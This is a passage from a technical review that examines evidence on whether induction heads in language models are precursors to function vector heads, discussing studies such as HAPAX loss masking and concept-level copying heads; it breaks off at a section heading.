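The combination conjecture can explain the decline only if a head's new function interferes with induction, perhaps because both use the same query and key weights. Otherwise, a head could perform induction on repeated text and something else on few-shot prompts and still keep a high induction score, because the random text used for that score contains no few-shot task.

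One way to compare the conjectures would be to remove these heads from a fully trained model and test how well it continues repeated text. If it does worse without them, the heads still help with copying and so have kept some of their induction function.

The precursor conjecture combines three claims: that induction heads appear earlier in training than FV heads, that some induction heads later become FV heads, and that FV heads can't develop without the induction stage. These claims need different evidence, because the first could be true without the second, and both could be true without the third.

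### Whether FV heads really form later

The order of appearance is the best supported of these claims, but part of the delay may come from how the FV score works. A head can get a high induction score as soon as it attends to the right tokens in random text, even if the model cannot yet name capitals or antonyms, whereas a high FV score requires the model to produce the right answers. Early in training, a head that carries task information might therefore get a low FV score because the rest of the model cannot yet use that information.

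Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint gives the right capital a probability of 0.03 on correct prompts and 0.01 on prompts with shuffled labels. Inserting one head's average output into the shuffled prompts raises the probability to 0.015, an FV score of 0.005. At a later checkpoint, the corresponding probabilities are 0.28, 0.04 and 0.10, so the FV score is 0.06. The score is twelve times as high, but the head restores the same share of what the shuffling removed:

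$$\frac{0.015 - 0.01}{0.03 - 0.01} = \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.28 - 0.04} = 0.25$$

In this example, the model has learned more capitals while the head's relative contribution has stayed the same. Dividing each head's effect by the total loss from shuffling would help separate what the model has learned from changes in the head's relative contribution, although the ratio would be unreliable at checkpoints where shuffling makes almost no difference.

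The few-shot results are some evidence that the delay is real. Accuracy starts to rise around step 1,000, so the models can do some of the tasks long before FV scores begin to rise. If FV heads were already responsible for that early performance, one would expect some of their effect to show up in the scores.

However, the accuracy is an average over many tasks, and the early gains might come from tasks that copying can solve. The similar 19-task test used by Kapl and colleagues includes picking the first word from a list of five and labeling news stories by topic, and the answers to both are usually somewhere in the prompt. A model could improve on these tasks while still failing at translation, and the average FV score over all tasks would stay low. Accuracy and FV curves for each task would show whether FV scores lag behind accuracy on tasks where copying doesn't help.

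Eight checkpoints also leave the timing imprecise. If, for example, two neighboring checkpoints were at steps 4,000 and 16,000, FV heads that formed at step 5,000 would first show up at step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy and induction scores might also appear to rise together even if one started several hundred steps earlier.

Much finer measurements are possible, since Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each model size, about 19 times as many as Yin and Steinhardt used. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a new 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps to see how induction patterns form. Measuring both scores that often in a larger model would cover the whole period in which the two kinds of head appear.

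With so few checkpoints, the timing of these changes is imprecise. Somewhat inaccurate dates would not reverse the overall order, because induction scores are already high at around step 1,000 and FV scores start to climb about 15,000 steps later. The imprecision matters more for individual heads. If a head's induction score fell before its FV score began to rise, the FV function could hardly have displaced the induction function. But both changes could fall between the same two checkpoints and look simultaneous.

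### Why the reverse change would be hard to see

The late rise of FV scores also weakens the claim that FV heads never become induction heads. A counterexample would be a head with a high FV score that later became an induction head, but FV scores are low everywhere early in training, when most induction heads form. A head that carried task information at step 500 and became an induction head at step 1,000 would look like an ordinary induction head with a low FV score.

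After step 16,000, Yin and Steinhardt could in principle have seen the reverse, such as a head that developed a high FV score by step 30,000, then lost it and became an induction head. They report no such head, which is evidence for a one-way process because this period covers almost 90% of training. But few new induction heads may form that late, which would leave few chances for the reverse to happen. The evidence is therefore much weaker than it would be if both scores could be high from the start.

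### Whether the same heads are reused

Some heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Judging what this means for the relationship between the groups requires knowing what happened to the other heads with high early induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt plot only the heads in the top 2% on one of the two scores, so their plots leave out heads that started with high induction scores and ended up in neither group.

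The table gives an invented example for a model with 1,024 heads.

| Early in training | Ends as FV head | Ends as induction head | Ends as neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High induction score | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Low induction score | 10 | 0 | 914 | 924 |

Half of the FV heads in this model started with high induction scores, so a plot of the final top heads would show many apparent conversions. But only 10% of the heads with high early induction scores became FV heads, and seven times as many ended up as neither FV heads nor induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt say both that many FV heads start as induction heads, which would be a fair description of this model, and that many induction heads evolve into FV heads, which would be misleading.

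The association in this example would still be strong. If early induction scores had no bearing on which heads became FV heads, only about two of the 20 FV heads would have started with high scores, instead of ten. In the real models, most heads probably never had high induction scores, so the conversions Yin and Steinhardt saw are unlikely to all be coincidence. Depth could explain part of the association, since both groups are concentrated in overlapping layers. Comparing FV heads with other heads from the same layers would test this.

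Becoming an FV head may not have caused the induction score to fall. If the scores of other induction heads fell just as much, the decline would be a general feature of training rather than evidence that one function had replaced another. The average over the top 2% cannot show whether other heads' scores fell as much. If Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads again at each checkpoint, new induction heads could replace declining ones and keep the average steady. If they followed the final top heads, they selected heads whose scores had stayed high. The right comparison group would be heads that had high induction scores early on and did not become FV heads, whether or not their scores later fell.

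The evidence on such heads is mixed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their copying behavior throughout training. This fits the idea that induction heads stay as they are unless they take on another function. But it is doubtful that even the 70-million-parameter Pythia has FV heads, so the 14-million-parameter result is weak evidence about models that have them. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that many heads' induction scores peaked early and then decayed in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. There were more of these heads than a top 2% FV set could hold, so at least some of the decline must have a cause other than heads becoming FV heads.

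One possible cause is the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first token of a text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks induction and attention sinks through training in three models. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the token that continues the repetition and none to the first token. If it later gives half of its attention to the first token, its induction score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though it still divides the rest in the same proportions. Yin and Steinhardt could check for this by measuring where the lost attention went.

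Heads also change roles in other ways. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) sorted the heads of OLMo-7B, another open model, into four types and found that many switched type or became inactive during training. Specialized heads often took on more general roles. A change from induction to FV could therefore be one example of a common process, which leaves open whether it happens more often than other changes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that in a circuit that picks the correct name to complete a sentence, individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same, so a head can stop performing a function without the model losing it.

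Kapl and colleagues' model started with four layers and grew during training. Each time it grew, it gained copies of existing heads, which then trained independently. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve final heads in the top 2% for induction back to the original four-layer model. Ten came from two heads in the same layer, which already had high induction scores before the model first grew. The other two came from heads that started with low scores and developed induction later.

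The twelve final FV heads came from eight original heads. Two of these, in the next layer, produced six of the FV heads, and the other six produced one each. The two early induction heads can therefore account for at most two of the twelve FV heads. Their copies could develop separately at many depths, but most remained induction heads or ended up in neither group.

This counts against the idea that a strong induction head generally turns into an FV head. It does not rule out conversion, because Kapl and colleagues report the FV scores of the FV lineages over time but not their induction scores, so some of those heads may have had high induction scores early on and lost them. The result also comes from a single training run with an unusual procedure. Plotting both scores for the FV heads of the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model would test the Pythia finding more directly. *The Dual-Route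 Model of Induction* (2025) tracks the induction scores of individual heads in OLMo-2 as well as Pythia 6.9B.

### Whether induction is a necessary step

If some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, a head can become an FV head without first being an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints, so they could have missed a brief induction stage in some of these heads. But the heads that do change from induction heads to FV heads keep high induction scores long enough to be seen at those checkpoints, so the low-scoring heads at least develop differently.

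FV heads that never performed induction might still depend on induction heads elsewhere in the model. Induction heads could, for instance, make the example outputs in a prompt more useful to the model, so that training would favor other heads learning to represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this kind of dependence when they speculate that induction "facilitates" learning the FV mechanism, which is weaker than saying that the mechanism could not develop without induction.

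A shared cause could produce the same order of events. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, and an FV head that attends to the example outputs may rely on them too, since each output follows an "A:". Induction heads could then appear first just because they are easier to learn. In that case, preventing induction heads from forming would not stop FV heads from developing, as long as the previous-token heads remained.

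Ablating heads in a finished model cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it shows only which heads affect the model's performance after training. Yin and Steinhardt count the small effect of removing induction heads as support for the precursor conjecture, but the effect would be the same if induction had never helped FV heads develop.

Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training and measuring how this affects the development of FV heads. The experiment would need a comparison run that removes other heads from the same layers, because losing any group of useful heads could slow learning in general. The removal would also have to continue throughout training, since the model might otherwise form new induction heads elsewhere. Şahin and colleagues describe the existing evidence for conversion as correlational. Their own intervention instead reduced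 how much training rewarded copying.

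## Training a model with less incentive to copy

Şahin and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model needs induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks, so they looked for a way to suppress induction during training. They first tried to act on the heads directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss for attention to the tokens that an induction head attends to. Induction scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random tokens, because their heads read the same information from a neighboring position.

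Next, they reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. With these resets, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as a normally trained one. When they also reset the optimizer's running averages for those heads, training stalled.

The penalty experiment raises the possibility that heads in the Pythia models still copy after their induction scores fall, using an attention pattern that the score doesn't measure. It doesn't show that they do, because ordinary training has no penalty pushing heads toward such a pattern.

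### The masking rule

Şahin and colleagues then changed what the model gains from copying. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. For a text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, it leaves the following positions out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

In words, tokens that the model could predict from an earlier matching pair do not count toward the loss. With $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of remaining positions, the model minimizes

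$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs Potter and Mrs Dursley left", with each word as a token, the second "Dursley" is masked from the loss because "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred. The second and third "Mrs" are not masked, because each follows a word that has not appeared before. Masked tokens stay in the text, so the model can still use them to predict later ones.

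The rule removes the reward for copying, and it also gives the model an incentive to lower the probability of tokens that an induction head would raise. For example, "Potter" counts toward the loss, and an induction head would have predicted "Dursley" there. At every counted position where the current token has occurred before, the token that followed it earlier is the wrong prediction, because the rule masks the positions where it would be right.

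The main experiment compares two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both use the Pythia configuration and were trained on the same text for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masks 31.7% of those tokens. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, masking as many tokens in each text as HAPAX would but choosing them at random.

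They also trained a stricter version, because copying can still help when tokens are nearly identical. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with very similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). The stricter version masks a position if both tokens of an earlier pair have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the corresponding tokens of the current pair. This removes 52.5% of tokens from the loss.

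### How much induction remained

At step 5,000, the normal model correctly continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the model with random masking and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Masking just as many tokens at random had almost no effect, so the loss of copying came from which tokens HAPAX masks.

The HAPAX model partly recovered its ability to copy later in training. Its copying accuracy was 86% below the normal model's at step 5,000 and 66% below by the end. The stricter version ended 89% below. Accuracy also fell on tasks with the answer in the prompt. For picking the first of five words, it dropped from 95.6% to 17.1%, no better than choosing at random.

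In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Scores in the HAPAX model rose gradually over about 1,800 steps instead of jumping. This version of the score averages only over the second copy of the random sequence, so it can reach 100%. The 80% threshold is high, so a head that peaked at 60% would not appear in either count.

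Şahin and colleagues also examined the outputs of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads. Six of them lowered the probability of the token that would continue the repetition, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. These six heads still perform the matching half of induction, but they then suppress the repeat. One would expect this if the masking rule makes repeats the wrong answer at every counted position.

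Şahin and colleagues give a different reason why matching persists. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining pieces of words, and later heads can match on their output without any training to copy. To test this, they took the output of layer 4 from the normal model at step 5,000, by which point a strong previous-token head had formed, and patched it into the same model before any training. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five induction heads at the end of normal training, so a head's starting weights may partly determine whether it becomes an induction head.

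### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The abstractive test covers 34 tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct answer is often among the examples and a model can succeed by copying it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran each task again using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the end of training.

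| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded | Stricter HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
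| Classification and multiple choice (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

On ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model scores only about one percentage point below the comparison model. The gap comes from the three classification and multiple-choice tasks, without which the HAPAX model would lead by about 20.4% to 18.8%. When the examples exclude the right answer, it leads by seven points overall and does significantly better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differ significantly.

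The HAPAX model's seven-point lead probably overstates its ability. The translation prompts, for example, put the same opening quotation mark before every answer. HAPAX trains the model to avoid tokens that have already followed the current one, which in these prompts are the answers in the examples. Avoiding them helps the model unless one of them is correct, in which case it hurts.

The effect is large on the sentiment task, which has only two labels. Excluding the right one from the prompt means all five examples carry the wrong label. This lowers the normal model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% but raises the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. A model could do well on this version just by giving a label that isn't in the prompt.

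The grammar and translation tasks allow a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely repeat and excluding the repeats barely changes the results. The HAPAX model does better on both. It forms past tenses correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model, and plurals 76.6%, compared with 63.9%. Part of this lead may also come from copying fewer wrong answers from the examples. But the HAPAX model only has to match the normal one to count against the view that strong induction heads are necessary.

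Both models do poorly on some of these tasks. On antonyms, the normal model scores 0.7% and the HAPAX model 2.2%, so the experiment cannot show whether weaker induction would hold back antonyms in a more capable model. A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models trained for about 25,000 steps gives some reassurance. In that pair, the HAPAX model scores 25.2% and the normal model 23.0% on ordinary prompts, and 30.3% and 18.4% with the answer excluded.

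The results for the stricter version are more mixed. It matches the normal model on capital cities (29.1% and 29.6%) and does better on translation, but its overall accuracy on ordinary prompts is about half the normal model's. This could be because it lost more of its induction ability or because it lost more than half of its training signal. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control that masks 52.5% of tokens at random, but the existing random control masks only as many tokens as ordinary HAPAX.

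### When abstractive ability appears

When the answer is excluded from the examples, abstractive accuracy starts to rise at similar times in the normal and HAPAX models. If induction heads had to form first, it should rise later under HAPAX. In two additional pairs of runs with different random seeds, accuracy stays below 3% until step 3,000 in both models and then rises.

If the Pythia models resemble these, this timing suggests that their first few-shot gains, around step 1,000, came mostly from tasks that copying can solve.

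In the additional normal runs, the token-loss difference peaks at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settles at about 0.42. Under HAPAX, it stays near zero until step 1,800 and then turns negative, meaning the model predicts the 500th token worse than the 50th. Repeated pairs become more common as a text goes on, so a model that avoids repeats does worse later in the text.

Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure using only positions where copying could not give the right token. The sudden jump in the normal model disappeared, and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal one. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues interpreted as the start of in-context learning in general seems to reflect copying, at least in these models.

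### Function vector heads in the HAPAX models

Abstractive accuracy is only indirect evidence about function vector (FV) heads. In Pythia, FV scores start to rise around step 16,000, long after step 3,000, so the first gains in abstractive accuracy could come from another mechanism or from heads whose FV scores are still low.

In an appendix, Şahin and colleagues looked for FV heads using the patching method of Todd and colleagues. They report that the HAPAX model can develop FV heads and that removing these heads harms abstractive performance more than removing heads with high induction scores. The ablation is needed because selecting the top 2% of heads by FV score would label some heads as FV heads in any model.

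The paper does not report how many FV heads formed, when they appeared, how their scores compared with those in the normal model, or whether any of them had high induction scores earlier. In a model with 128 heads, the top 2% would be about three heads. One of them could be the head that exceeded 80% for induction, and the others could have gone through a weaker induction phase. The result therefore shows that FV heads can form when induction is much weaker than usual, but not that each FV head formed without any induction stage.

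Short training is another limitation. The main runs end less than 4,000 steps after FV heads appear in Pythia, whose full training is about seven times as long. FV scores in Pythia keep rising until the end of training, so a HAPAX model could have early FV heads and still fall behind later. The two additional seeds stop earlier than the main runs, at 18,000 steps, and use different hardware and numerical precision.

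Ablating the top two previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with their keys, brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero. The same kind of ablation reduced accuracy less in the HAPAX model and less still in the stricter one. In ordinary training, abstractive ability may depend on previous-token heads but not on induction heads. HAPAX seems to produce models that rely less on either kind of head.

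### How induction scores decay in normal training

In the normally trained 1-billion-parameter model, induction scores peaked early and then declined in too many heads for all of them to have become FV heads. The two additional normal runs showed the same pattern, with eight heads above 80% in one and nine in the other.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline mainly to heads taking on the FV function. The decline was already visible in runs of 18,000 steps, so much of it probably happened before step 16,000, when FV heads appear in Pythia. Some heads may have switched functions, but induction scores fall often enough that a fall in a head that later becomes an FV head needs no special explanation.

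### Other ways of changing the training data

By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* claims direct causal evidence that induction heads and in-context learning are linked. It estimates how much each training sample contributes to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples contain highly repetitive material, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed induction heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. In-context learning changed in the same direction.

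This result conflicts with the HAPAX results only if the affected in-context learning includes abstractive tasks. A measure dominated by copying would rise and fall with the strength of induction heads in both experiments. The smaller models may also lack FV heads. Removing whole samples takes away everything the model could have learned from them, whereas HAPAX keeps every text and excludes individual tokens from the loss.

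Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite of HAPAX by adding material that rewards copying. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural texts interspersed with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed both directions. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

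The snippets increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text mixed with snippets averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. On 19 tasks taken from Todd and colleagues, the model trained only on natural text did best. Training on natural text may already produce as much induction as is useful for these tasks, so the result doesn't show that models could do without induction.

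Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text concentrates induction in fewer, more important heads. But they did not exempt FV heads from removal, so some of the loss could come from heads with both functions. Each layer in their models has at most 24 heads, so 2% is less than half a head. If they removed at least one head per layer, they removed at least 4% of the model's heads, including some from layers that may have no real induction heads.

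### Evidence that later mechanisms reuse induction heads

Even if a model can learn abstractive tasks without a sudden increase in strong induction heads, it might build on those heads when it has them. Two studies of small models trained on artificial tasks show how this could happen.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence has two labeled images and a third to label, and one of the first two always shows the same character as the third. A model can solve the task by finding the matching image and copying its label, as an induction head would. Because each character keeps its label throughout training, the model can instead learn each character's label and choose it from the two in the sequence.

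Swapping the two labels in the sequence shows which strategy a model uses. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while a model that uses the other strategy gives the label it learned in training. In this test, the models copied at first and later switched almost completely to the learned labels.

The second-layer induction heads took part in both strategies. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at each checkpoint with the one from the end of training, and this hardly changed the model's behavior at checkpoints after the initial jump in copying. The switch between strategies came from the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

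A head can therefore lose its induction behavior with little change to its own weights, because the information it receives has changed. In a language model, this could lower a head's induction score while the head keeps doing much the same computation for another purpose. Yin and Steinhardt's plots of induction and FV scores could not distinguish such a head from one that learned a different computation.

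The later strategy, however, did not depend on the earlier one. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, copying never emerged, but the learned-label strategy developed on nearly the same schedule. One-layer models, which cannot form the induction circuit, also developed this strategy.

The slower strategy of using learned labels also helped models learn to copy. On data that only copying could solve, models made little progress for a long time. They learned quickly when given a fully trained second layer from a model that had ended up using learned labels. A second layer from a model that had never learned to copy also worked if it was taken from the middle of that model's training. Copying appeared first in the main experiment partly because the model was already developing components of the slower strategy. The order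 in which two mechanisms appear therefore does not show which depends on the other.

These models are very different from the ones in which researchers have found FV heads. They have 16 heads, the right label is always in the sequence, and the study does not measure FV scores. The learned-label strategy combines labels in the prompt with knowledge from training, which is more like task recognition than like naming a capital that the prompt never mentions.

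*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a setup closer to that case. Each sequence has four item-label pairs and one more item to label. Three tasks give the same items different labels, so the model has to infer from the pairs which task applies. The main experiments do not deliberately include the item to be labeled among the pairs, so copying is not a general solution.

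A two-layer model with one head per layer learned this in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | First-layer head | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item |
| 2 | About 75% | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the new item |
| 3 | 100% | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the joined pairs |

In the second phase, the labels alone can rule out some answers. Suppose two tasks would label the new item A and B respectively, and no two items share a label within a task. If A already appears beside another item, the answer must be B. This does not require matching each label to its example, and accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels also rises in this phase.

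In the third phase, the first-layer head acts as a previous-token head, as in the induction circuit. The second layer then uses the joined pairs to infer the task instead of copying one label. Minegishi and colleagues take this shared first step to mean that learning to copy also contributes to inferring tasks. That is a reasonable guess, but their main models never had an induction phase. Their results therefore show that the two mechanisms have a component in common, but not that an induction head turned into something else.

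The heads changed roles between phases, but the model had only one head per layer, so no other head in the layer could take on the new role. In models with more heads, different heads took on different roles in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly. One head in a two-head model still showed the second-phase pattern before the third-phase one, so heads can change roles even when others are available.

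Here too, the model reached 100% accuracy without going through the first two phases when Minegishi and colleagues allowed only the third-phase attention patterns from the start. They also tested GPT-2 XL on film reviews and found that, on average, label tokens attended to their reviews mainly in early layers, and the end of the prompt attended to the labels mainly in later ones. This fits the third-phase circuit, but averages over all the heads in a layer cannot show whether any head had changed roles.

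### Which claims about development hold up

There is still good evidence that induction heads appear before FV heads in ordinary training. HAPAX suggests a reason. Nearly a third of the tokens in the training text can be predicted from an earlier matching pair, so a simple copying mechanism greatly reduces the loss as soon as it forms. This would make induction heads appear first even if FV heads did not depend on them.

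The claim that some induction heads later become FV heads is plausible but less certain. The direct evidence in language models is still Yin and Steinhardt's observation of individual Pythia heads. The small models show that a later mechanism can reuse an induction head through a change in an earlier layer. They cannot show how often this happens in a language model or whether FV heads arise this way.

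The claim that induction must come first is the weakest of the three. The sudden rise of strong induction heads is not necessary for the abstractive ability that models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters reach early in training. FV heads can probably form without it too, although weak induction could still have helped. Şahin and colleagues saved their main models every 100 steps and have released checkpoints, so measuring each head's induction and FV scores over training could show whether the FV heads in the HAPAX model ever behaved like induction heads. Even if they never did, FV heads could still depend on weak induction elsewhere in the model. Ruling that out would require a model with no induction at all.

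## Heads that copy whole words and their relation to function vector heads

The induction score tests how a head copies single tokens, but many words consist of several. A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word's translation may have a different number of pieces. Copying one token at a time is little help in translating such a word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words and compared them with FV heads. They call these heads concept induction heads, and they call the familiar kind token induction heads. (The concept heads of Opiełka and colleagues are something else: they represent a relation such as "antonym", not a word.)

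The study covers Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The results for Pythia are less clear, possibly because its training used 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the other models.

### Two scores for copying

Each test prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a multi-token word. After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by the word's first token. In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the word is no longer there to copy.

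Feucht and colleagues take one head's output at the last random token of the original prompt, just before the word starts again, and patch it into the same position in the corrupted prompt. The concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the word's second token:

$$S_C(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[ P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}_c,\ a \leftarrow a(p_c)) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}_c) \Big]$$

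Here $p_c$ is the original prompt for the word $c$, $\tilde{p}_c$ is the corrupted one, and $c_2$ is the word's second token. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains 1,024 names and phrases from a dataset of facts.

For "waxwing", the token right after the patched position is "w". A head that carries only "w" has no obvious way to make "ax" more likely one step later, especially since "w" is already in both prompts, so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word.

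The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the rise in the probability of the first random token. Like the FV score, but unlike the attention-based induction score, both copying scores measure a head's causal effect on the model's predictions. The FV score averages a head's output over many prompts, while the copying scores use its output from a single prompt, so information about a particular word contributes to the scores.

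A head could also raise the probability of a word's second token by copying short lists of arbitrary tokens. Feucht and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect was at least three times smaller than for the second token of a real word. They call this preliminary evidence, and the comparison favors real words because a model may already give "ax" a fairly high probability after "w", while a random second token starts near zero. With invented numbers, adding 1 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.23, but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.003.

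The concept copying scores are tiny. Head 1 in layer 14 has the highest score in Llama-2-7b, at 0.0011, and the next head scores about a tenth of that. Further down the ranking, heads differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the scores alone are weak evidence that all the high-ranked heads copy words.

### How the two kinds of copying head differ

Concept copying and token copying scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. In each model, only a few heads rank in the top 64 on both scores, and about four would do so by chance in a model with 1,024 heads.

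Some of this separation comes from how the concept copying score works. The patch changes the residual stream at one position, but the model predicts the second token at the next position, so heads in later layers have to carry the information across. A head in the last layer therefore gets a concept copying score of zero, whatever it copies. The token copying score has no such restriction. Feucht and colleagues found most concept heads in early-middle layers and token heads scattered more widely, often in late layers. One would expect part of this pattern from the scoring alone.

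Token heads and concept heads also differ in where they attend. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token, "window", and concept heads attend to its last token, "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather the meaning of a word at its last token. In Llama-2-7b, the concept copying score has a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of the upcoming word.

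The token copying score has a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next random token, so a linear relationship accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying. This attention measure is close to the usual induction score, but gives less weight to tokens with small value vectors. The usual score is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which heads copy tokens.

Some concept heads also place as much as 20% of their attention on the next random token. That could be enough to rank them well above the typical head on the induction score without putting them in the top 2%. In Yin and Steinhardt's results, FV heads rank in this same range, so part of the reported link between FV and induction scores might come from heads that copy words.

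### What each kind of head is needed for

Feucht and colleagues tested the heads on lists of vocabulary. A prompt might give ten French words and then the English translations of the first nine, and the model has to supply the tenth. In other versions, the model has to give synonyms or antonyms, change capitalization, or exactly copy English words or random strings of tokens. For each version, the researchers mean-ablated increasing numbers of the top concept heads or the top token heads.

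| Task in Llama-2-7b | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Each ablation damages a task that the other leaves intact, so general harm to the model cannot explain the results. A model can copy English words either by their meaning or token by token, which would explain why neither ablation alone has much effect on copying them.

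Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, for example changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that does the same thing. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that the models kept the meaning and lost the exact tokens.

The separation is weaker in some cases. Removing concept heads did less damage to translation when the words were single tokens. Removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens in OLMo-2-7b, and removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-6.9b. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in a model with so little training. If so, comparisons of FV heads with induction heads in Pythia models may not apply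 to models trained for longer.

In a later paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, three of the same researchers (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) looked for the difference in the heads' weights. They multiplied the value and output matrices of each of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b, summed the products and applied the result to the model's representations of words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the transformed representations and 47% with the original ones. The weights of the token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

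Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less than FV heads for few-shot accuracy. Notes on the project page of *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggest that token induction heads contribute little because few-shot tasks rarely require verbatim copying, while concept induction heads may contribute more. Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens, so their ablations probably left many concept induction heads in place. Their results therefore do not show that few-shot learning can work without copying words.

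### How concept copying relates to the FV score

Concept copying scores and FV scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. In each Llama model, one head ranks first on both scores by a large margin. In Llama-2-7b, this is head 1 in layer 14.

Feucht and colleagues note that the correlations are strongest in the Llama models, which have these outliers, and not particularly strong otherwise. One extreme head can produce a noticeable correlation. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head that is 10 standard deviations above the mean on both scores adds about 100 / 1,024 ≈ 0.10 to the correlation. Recomputing the correlations without the top head, or from ranks, would show how strongly the two scores are related across the other heads.

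Removing FV heads lowers accuracy on translation, synonym and antonym tasks, much as removing concept heads does, but the two groups may still do different things. Translating a word requires information about both which word to translate and which language to use, and losing either would lower accuracy.

### Swapping head outputs between translation prompts

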